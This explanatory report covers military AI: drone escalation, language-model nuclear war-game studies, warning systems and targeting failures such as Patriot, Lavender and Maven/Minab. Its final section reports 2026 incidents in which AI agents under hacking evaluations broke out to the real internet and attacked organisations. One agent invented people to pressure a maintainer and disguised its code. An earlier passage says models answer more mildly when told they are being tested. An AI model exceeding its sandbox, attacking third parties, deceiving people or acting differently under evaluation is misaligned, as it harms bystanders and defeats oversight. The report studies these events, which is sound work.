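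Governments have behaved in much the same way. Turkey destroyed a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded by bombing Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike. President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board. In 2023 Russian pilots harassed an American drone until it crashed into the Black Sea, and no war followed.

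Leaders have also kept control after people died. North Korea killed 31 Americans when it shot down a reconnaissance aircraft in 1969, and a Chinese fighter pilot died in a collision with an American spy plane in 2001. The 1969 attack led to a large American mobilisation, but neither incident led to war. Leaders who want to avoid a war can usually find a way, and blaming faulty software might give them another. A government could accept that excuse more easily if it had lost only machines and no people.

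This is good evidence that losing a drone provokes less than losing a crew, but it covers only part of the danger. In the experiment and these incidents, people controlled the drones and people decided to attack them. Nobody tested how a government would react if a rival's machine killed its sailors and the rival called it a mistake. Lin-Greenberg's teams were also all American and did not face a live opponent who could hit back.

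Restraint may invite more attacks. In another of Lin-Greenberg's games, players were more willing to shoot down drones because they expected little retaliation. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could bring a stronger response. If drones halved the chance that a clash would lead to war but made clashes five times as common, the total risk of war would be two and a half times as high.

No war has begun this way, but that is only somewhat reassuring because rival autonomous systems have seldom met in peacetime. Even if 100 armed encounters had all ended without war, the chance of war in each could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

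### Why a war might be harder to stop

CNAS also warned that autonomy could make wars harder to end. A ceasefire works only if the order reaches the forces fighting, and a drone that has cut its radio link to avoid jamming, as Ukrainian drones allegedly did at Chasiv Yar, cannot receive that order.

A small drone that doesn't receive a ceasefire order soon stops being a threat, because its battery runs out in well under an hour. Loitering munitions last longer, and an uncrewed submarine or a mine could remain dangerous for weeks. Designers can program a weapon to switch itself off at a set time, but the other side has to trust that they did. If a drone struck a barracks six hours after a ceasefire, the victims would not know whether someone had broken the agreement or the drone had not received the order. Opponents of the ceasefire on either side could exploit that doubt.

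Lower casualties could also prolong a war by reducing the pressure on a government to settle. The war in Ukraine is not a test of this idea because both armies have lost very large numbers of people.

### Language models as simulated leaders

Leaders may ask AI models for advice during a crisis, so researchers have tested what the models recommend. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let language models govern invented countries and scored how far they escalated. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons, according to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Another 2024 study found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China. The models in both studies are now obsolete,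 but researchers have since reused the methods. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), for example, adapted Rivera's design to study legal risk, moral harm and regional bias.

The most widely reported recent results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Three models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) played 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

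At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one, mainly because it escalated much more readily under a deadline.

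Three moves ended in all-out nuclear war, but only one, by Gemini, was deliberate. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action and a random accident in the game escalated it. Payne had given each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew about it. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and objects that some of the published totals treat them as the models' choices. The accidents show how an unintended move can look deliberate to an opponent, but Payne set their frequency, so the games cannot show how often they would happen in reality.

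The rules may also explain some of the aggression. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, in proportion to how much more escalatory its action was, and a side that gained enough territory won. Combat wore down both sides' forces, but a model told to win still had good reason to escalate.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that such goals could be the main cause. League and Dawson, analysts at the US Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, put AI players in a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The players avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only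 a few times, and their set-up differed from Payne's in more than one way, so they do not claim to have found the cause.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points instead to the texts that models learn from. Classic works on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve in far more depth than how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private.

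Payne's results give some support to both explanations. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently with and without a deadline, so the structure of the game matters. But the three models behaved differently from one another under the same rules, which the rules alone cannot explain. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only the goals and how players choose their moves.

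Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use with a different method. They gave eight models 151 crisis and arms control scenarios, with many variations, and asked every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers. The models chose nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

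The 2 percent figure is a share of answers and Payne's 95 percent is a share of games, so the gap between them is smaller than it looks. If each of the roughly 31 choices in one of Payne's games had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 percent of games would include at least one strike. The rest of the gap must have other causes, such as the rules, the choice of models or the way each move influenced the next.

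The models' advice was also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked only once would not know that the model might give the opposite advice if asked again.

Models may also behave better when it is clear that they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding a sentence saying that they were being tested for alignment with human values reduced the average from about 21 to 7, and the rating fell for all 20 models. The chance of success was the biggest factor for 17 models without the added sentence, but civilian casualties were the biggest factor for 12 once it was included. A reassuring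 result in an obvious safety test may therefore be a poor guide to the advice a model would give in a military headquarters.

### What a simulated leader can show

Panda and Reddie argue that games between models are evidence about the models, not about how people would behave in a war. A real president can die in the war, has advisers who may object or resign, and may remember photographs of Hiroshima with horror. Payne suggests that such fear helped Kennedy and Khrushchev step back in 1962, and that models may lack it.

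Games with human players are an imperfect guide too, because no lives are at stake. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), a 1983 US war game called Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, which shocked the participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. The game could not predict a war, but it was useful because it exposed a bad assumption.

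Simulated leaders can be useful in the same way. They can reveal that a model makes different decisions between runs, or more reckless ones near a deadline, which a ministry would want to know before buying it. They cannot show how likely war is, and nobody can check their nuclear decisions against real ones, because no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war. For governments that keep people in charge, a more relevant experiment would give some human players an AI adviser and compare their choices with those of players without one.

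### Nuclear warning and command

AI is entering the nuclear field mainly through sensors and analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that AI will play a larger role in US nuclear forces, starting with early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. SIPRI (2026) reports that AI also improves China's systems for command, surveillance and reconnaissance. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars then track the missiles. Software can help distinguish a launch from harmless events and combine reports from many sensors.

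Analysts worry more that a person will start a nuclear war because of a false warning than that a government will deliberately let a machine start one. This is because no government is openly proposing to hand over the decision, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of it. However, there is one argument for deliberate automation. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems could be more credible because humans had less control over them.

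The best-known false alarm occurred on 26 September 1983. Nazir and Imtiaz, in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, describe how the Soviet warning system alerted Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov that the United States had launched five missiles. The system rated the alert at its highest confidence level, but Petrov correctly judged it to be false. An officer with a stronger automation bias might have reported it as a real attack.

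A false alarm is most dangerous during a crisis, when leaders have good reason to believe it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, as it might be in calm times, an alarm has only about a 1 percent chance of being real. If that day's chance of an attack is instead one in a thousand, perhaps because two patrols have just sunk each other's boats, the same alarm is about 91 percent likely to be real.

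This also underlies the argument that better warning could calm a crisis. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, one would occur about every 270 years instead of every 27. Leaders who trusted their sensors could also wait for confirmation instead of acting on an ambiguous signal. NTI (2025), a nuclear security organisation, lists greater confidence in warnings as a possible benefit of AI and related technologies, and new pathways to escalation as a risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 roundtable that considered both the dangers of AI in nuclear command and its possible uses in reducing nuclear risk.

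The argument holds only if the improvement is real and officers do not trust the system too much. Engineers have few, if any, real attacks on which to train or test a warning program. Officers who almost never see a false alarm may be less prepared to doubt one than Petrov was.

Better sensors for detecting missile launches may also help to find the mobile launchers and submarines that states rely on to retaliate after a first strike. A government that feared losing those weapons would have a reason to use them early in a crisis. SIPRI reports that Chinese experts worry about AI weakening nuclear deterrence in general. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes that nuclear-armed states discuss automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could block a machine's order, but it would not protect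 against a president believing a false warning.

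## How do autonomous systems fail, and who is harmed?

Autonomous systems and targeting software fail when they meet conditions unlike their training data, when an enemy deceives them, when information does not pass between their components, and when operators trust them too much. The best-documented failures have killed friendly aircrew and civilians. Several of these faults usually occurred together, so the blame can rarely be placed only on the software or only on the people.

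### How the failures happen

Older weapons such as the Patriot air-defence system follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace which rule led to a mistaken shot. A recognition program instead learns from labelled examples, and its accuracy can fall sharply on images unlike those examples. The Pentagon's Project Maven had this problem, according to a paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group. Maven's computer vision had learned from images of Afghanistan and was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine when Russia invaded. The developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data.

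Such a program may assign as much confidence to its wrong answers as to its right ones. Maven was about 60 percent accurate, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad conditions.

Enemies can cause errors deliberately. Researchers have made an image-recognition program mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign by sticking tape on the stop sign. An enemy with access to the training data could "poison" it, for example by labelling civilian vehicles as military, and the finished program would repeat the error without any sign of a fault. The experts who read the code from the captured Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia could also use it to design decoys.

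A more ordinary failure is a broken link between components. One part of a system may have the right information, but it never reaches the part that needs it because a radio is missing, a code has not arrived or two databases do not share records.

Automation bias grows as a system succeeds, because an operator who has watched it work correctly for months has little to do and less and less reason to check it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, quotes a general in *Patriot Wars* (2017) who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". During that minute the operator has to work out what is happening, decide whether the machine is wrong, and act.

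### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot missile system can run in semi-automatic mode, where an operator must authorise each shot, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. The guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army came to trust it.

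On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft had just begun its descent when Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no answer. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

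British investigators found a long list of contributing faults:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world. They should have been narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because it lost power, and the crew did not know.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
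- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
- Planners had not taken the Patriot batteries' positions into account when they set the route home.
- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

Had the crew waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

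Commanders then tried to restore human control by putting the Patriot launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made them ready. They left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor turned on its seeker near the end of its flight, found no missile, and hit a US Navy F/A-18 that happened to be there, killing the pilot.

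An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the shot in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do. He had warned in 1992 that relying on the automatic mode would lead to trouble. An Army investigator later told him that his paper had predicted everything that happened.

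The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified three main shortfalls. The encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The air-defence systems did not share information well. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were few missiles and a very large number of friendly aircraft. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system as a case study in how an organisation's policies and procedures can encourage automation bias.

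The Army added oversight of decisions to fire and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But according to Hawley, by 2017 it had not made training substantially longer, and similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

### When targets are rare

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 objects in an area are military, and that a recognition program is right 95 percent of the time on both military and civilian objects. On average, it flags 9.5 of the 10 military objects and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 990 civilian ones, or 49.5. Only about 16 percent of the 59 objects it flags are therefore military. That share is much higher where military objects are common.

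| Military objects among 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16 percent |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68 percent |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95 percent |

The same program could therefore work well against an armoured column and badly in a town. For 90 percent of its flags in the town to be correct, it would have to classify about 99.9 percent of civilian objects correctly. Human review helps, but perhaps not enough. If officers caught four out of five false flags and approved every real target, the approved list would still contain about as many civilian objects as military ones.

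Patriot's record in a real war shows that errors can be rare per sortie and still make up a large share of a system's engagements. During the 30 days that the Defense Science Board studied, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down friendly aircraft twice. That was one error in about 20,500 sorties, but 18 percent of Patriot's 11 engagements. The error rate per radar observation was even lower than the rate per sortie, since many batteries could observe the same aircraft on the same flight.

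### Targeting software in Gaza

The most detailed public account of targeting software in Gaza appeared in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. It relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who described a program called Lavender that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war, Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. Another program, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack.

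Officers said they sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. They also said a check of several hundred names had found about 10 percent to be wrong. That 10 percent is the share of flagged people who were not militants, so it already accounts for militants being a minority. If the rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. This is not an estimate of mistaken killings, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and the error rate would change with the score that officers required.

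The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. An outside audit could check the two accounts against the time stamps on approvals and the share of names that officers rejected.

If the officers' account is right, the short reviews were a choice. Checking 37,000 names for ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours. Seventeen officers, a small number for an army at war, could do that in about six weeks by working 60 hours a week.

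People, not software, set the rules that led to much of the harm in Gaza. According to the same officers, the army permitted strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians, and it often attacked men at home with their families. Even an error-free target list would have led to many civilian deaths under these rules, so the death toll does not measure Lavender's accuracy.

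### Maven and the school in Minab

Senior American officials have said publicly that they used Maven to choose targets in Iran. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the software identified high-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude, and that the combined system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That is an average of about one every 86 seconds, but it does not show how long officers spent on each target, because many people work in parallel and staffs prepare fixed targets long before a war. Review times and rejection rates are not public.

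On that first day, 28 February 2026, missiles hit a primary school beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

President Trump said on 7 March, without giving evidence, that Iran had hit the school. A day later, according to ProPublica, the investigative group Bellingcat authenticated a video of an American-made Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and no other party to the war is known to have Tomahawks. As of June, the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. The Associated Press (2026) found that the Pentagon had not formally released its findings more than 120 days after the strike, although the military had evidence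 almost immediately that the school had been hit.

Leaked information points mainly to old intelligence. The site was once an Iranian naval facility, and an American analyst noticed in 2019 that it had changed. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst's note did not reach the people choosing targets because the relevant systems were not connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three people who told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old target information. An official quoted in a CNN report carried by the broadcaster KEYT said the failures went back years.

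Whether AI contributed to the deadly school strike in Iran is unresolved. In March, former military officials told Semafor that people had supplied Maven with outdated data (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). A Ukrainian drone developer whom Livingstone interviewed also thought the missile had simply flown to the coordinates it was given, though he had no inside knowledge. US Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had played a role, citing the investigation.

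But software may still have contributed, even if the data was outdated. A program that merges many databases can show a record from before 2019 alongside one from last week, and an officer in a hurry may not notice the difference. If Maven ranked the site highly or recommended a weapon for it, it helped turn an outdated record into a strike. Investigators could determine whether this happened from the log of what Maven proposed, how old the intelligence it displayed was, and who approved the target.

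### Why armies should care

International humanitarian law already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Verification failures also harm the side that causes them, so they are a security problem as well as a legal one.

Patriot killed three allied airmen in two shootdowns in 2003 and made coalition pilots fear their own defences. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so in Hawley's view the order effectively removed Patriot from the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Against a better-armed enemy, the loss of trust could have led to more deaths than the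 shootdowns did.

Civilian deaths can strengthen an enemy. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra et al., 2010) found that insurgent violence in Afghanistan rose for months in districts where international forces had killed civilians. It found no similar effect in Iraq, so the damage depends on the war. Civilian deaths can also do political damage. After Minab, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth about the use of AI in the strikes, and UN human rights experts called for an investigation. A mistaken strike could also draw another country into a war.

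Responsibility is hard to assign because many people contribute to a decision. At Minab, those people may have included the analyst who wrote the note, the staff who maintained the database, the company that built the software and the officer who approved the strike. A mistaken attack may not be a war crime, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge, and each person may have made only a small, honest error. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* and the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) examine how the law applies when the information behind a strike is wrong.

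A state remains responsible for unlawful acts by its armed forces even if no court can convict an individual, so victims may still have a remedy. But individuals have less incentive to fix the system if none of them can be convicted. In the F/A-18 case, the recommended punishment was for the officer closest to the shot, not for those who had chosen the software, the mode or the training.

### Would people do better?

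People also make deadly mistakes without AI. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, so a more automated system might have saved the passengers.

Too little automation can also cause deaths. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot intercepted eight of the nine Iraqi missiles it engaged in 2003, and probably the ninth. None of the nine caused casualties among coalition forces. Hawley supports heavy automation against large missile salvos because people cannot keep up with them.

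Supporters of precise machines argue that they do not panic or tire, and that they can wait for a clearer view when no crew is in danger. But reducing the harm from each strike may not reduce total harm. If software halved the civilian deaths per strike but let an army carry out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half. The army might argue that the extra strikes would end the war sooner, which is possible but needs separate evidence.

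The available comparisons are weak. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation, examined American strikes in Somalia after Maven arrived there in December 2017 and found no evidence that the software had reduced civilian harm. However, the Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes used Maven, and Trump had loosened the rules for attacks in Somalia earlier that year, which might have led to more deaths even without the software.

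Shabibi also describes a 2019 raid in Syria, in which Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor says they were farm workers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. If he is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal error was treating it as a threat. Better detection alone does not prevent that error and can create more chances to make it.

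A fair test would give the same sensor data to teams with and without the software, using places where later evidence had established what each object was. It would count the civilian objects that each team approved as targets and the military ones that it missed, under different time limits and with different proportions of real targets. In war, armies would have to record which strikes began with a software recommendation and let independent investigators compare civilian deaths per strike, per military target destroyed and in total.

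### Five seconds to decide

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive weapons that must respond without delay would be exempt.

The number comes from research on how quickly people understand a new situation. According to ARI, people can barely do this in less than three seconds, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. One of the studies it cites was a laboratory test in which people had to take in the traffic around an automated car. A driver deciding whether the next lane is clear has an easier task than an officer deciding whether a distant figure is carrying a weapon.

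Past failures give little reason to think the five-second minimum would help much. ARI itself argues that Patriot operators with less than ten seconds had no real control, which weakens its case for a minimum of five. It also says the crew that shot down the Tornado had under ten seconds, whereas the British inquiry found that they had about a minute. If the inquiry is right, even a minute was not enough to save the Tornado. Patriot would probably also have qualified for the defensive exemption. More time did not prevent the failures in Gaza, where officers reportedly took 20 seconds, or at Minab, where the United States had nearly seven years to act on the analyst's note.

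The rule also conflicts with the main military reason for autonomy. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive a human decision, so commanders facing heavy jamming would routinely need waivers. ARI acknowledges that operators need training and displays that explain a recommendation, as well as time. The proposal's main merit may be that the waivers would make commanders justify removing people from a decision and show Congress how often they did it.

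ARI's other proposal addresses more of the known causes. Before the Pentagon signs a contract, the developer would have to document the training data, the conditions in which the system works, its known failures and the uses it is unsuitable for. Maven's users could have learned about the missing images of Ukraine from such a document.

### Who would do the testing?

Someone outside the programme has to check what developers report. The Pentagon's main independent check is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic trials by the armed services and reports to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and the cut would save more than $300 million a year. That saving is about half of one percent of the $54.6 billion the Pentagon later requested for its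 autonomous warfare group.

The services still run their own trials, so the cut does not end testing. But a service that wants a weapon has a reason to play down its faults. Patriot shows that an outside office can find faults but can't force the Army to act on them. Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's operational tests from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that crews in trials would have shot down friendly aircraft if they had been using real missiles. A 1996 Pentagon report described "very high" levels of such errors in the early 1990s. The Army still went to war in 2003 with crews it had taught to trust the system.

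In their Council on Foreign Relations article, Horowitz and Kahn point out that a weapon with a general-purpose language model would need far more testing, because the model can do so many different things. They doubt that the model would add much military value.

Rare errors are also hard to find. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system attacks a friendly aircraft less than once in 20,000 encounters, testers need about 60,000 encounters without a mistake. Only simulation could provide that many, and it may leave out whatever causes the failure in war, such as the interference behind the false missile track of 2003. Records of near misses in the field and regular tests of how well crews catch the system's errors would help. Yet *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, from DSIAC, a Pentagon-sponsored information centre, notes that the Army continued to judge the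 readiness of Patriot units by the maintenance and replacement of their equipment.

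## Is losing control of AI systems a present danger?

In 2026, while developers were testing how well their AI agents could hack, the agents broke into the computers of several organisations that nobody had told them to attack. One form of loss of control is therefore a present danger, but there is much less evidence for two other, more serious forms.

### Three meanings of loss of control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, note that "loss of control" has become a prominent term among academics, AI companies and governments. People use it loosely to describe at least three different situations.

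An agent may exceed its limits during a single task. For example, someone asks it to solve a puzzle on a practice network, and it breaks into a real company's server to look for the answer. It is still working on the puzzle, and it stops when somebody ends the run.

A system may persistently resist correction, for example by hiding its actions from its operators, copying itself to other machines or undoing changes to its instructions. Ending the run would then no longer solve the problem.

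People may also lose control without any system misbehaving, by gradually handing over decisions until they can no longer take them back. A headquarters that has let software assign its drones for ten years may have nobody left who can do the job by hand. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that applies safety engineering to AI, describes loss of control as more an unfolding process than a single decisive moment, which best fits this kind of gradual handover.

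### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The largest incident began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI meant its agents to work alone and without internet access, and it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions to the exercises.

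OpenAI gave a fuller account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and the login details for the company's messaging platform. They also took control of part of OpenAI's research network, but did not affect its customers' data. *Is AI getting out of control?* (Chua, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, which found that more than 1,200 agents were involved and about 700 took part directly in the attack.

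Hugging Face's staff and its own security agents detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later. An OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what that meant.

The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most agents already had the hidden text, but they had inferred from a public paper that the scoring would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version did not check this. The exercises were part of the problem, because OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another.

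### Anthropic's cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases among 141,006 test runs. In each case, Anthropic had asked a Claude model to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network and told the model it had no internet access. The connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm.

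Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real computers installed within about an hour, and then entered a security company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

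Anthropic at first considered these cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It revised this view in a later assessment, which added a fourth case, from January 2026, and identified two faults in the models' behaviour. One was biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. The company regretted using what Claude had written to make strong claims about what it believed.

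### The AI Security Institute and Kimi K3

The *Incident Report* published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 4 August reports that AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The agents had to solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, so none of them escaped. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless.

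On 28 July, security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented harm.

Nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5, which overstepped in about 21 percent of its 43 runs. In Anthropic's first review, the figure was six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The two rates measure different things, since AISI's agents all had an open connection and some had a prompt that wrongly implied there was no permitted solution. How often such behaviour occurs evidently depends a great deal on the test, so neither figure is much of a guide to ordinary use.

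Wired reported the mildest case on 6 August. Frontier Security, an American start-up, was testing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on defensive security tasks. According to *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026), the model found it could reach GitHub and searched there for the answers. It attacked nobody and did no damage. Frontier Security partly blamed the test environment, which used free software from AISI. AISI replied that users are responsible for configuring the software.

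Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) points out that the answers were freely available, so the case does not show that Kimi K3 would have held back if it had needed to hack something. The case matters mainly because anyone can download and run the model.

### Official responses

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the European Commission's AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the office had already found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

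The European Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

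However, the EU's AI Act exempts research, and the agents carried out their attacks during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but some legal experts doubt that the Act covers them. If the experts are right, the Act does not cover the testing stage, when a developer is finding out what a new model can do.

OpenAI also locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause in outside hacking tests of unreleased models and in some higher-risk training. Anthropic now asks outside testers to cut off internet access by default, check that each exercise has a solution, and tell the model what is off limits. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's cases independently.

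### The case that these are early signs of a security threat

The incidents did little damage compared with attacks directed by people in the same year. Those who see the incidents as a national security threat are concerned about what the agents could do. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in working systems and combined them over several days, without a person choosing the victim. The company called the incident a "warning shot".

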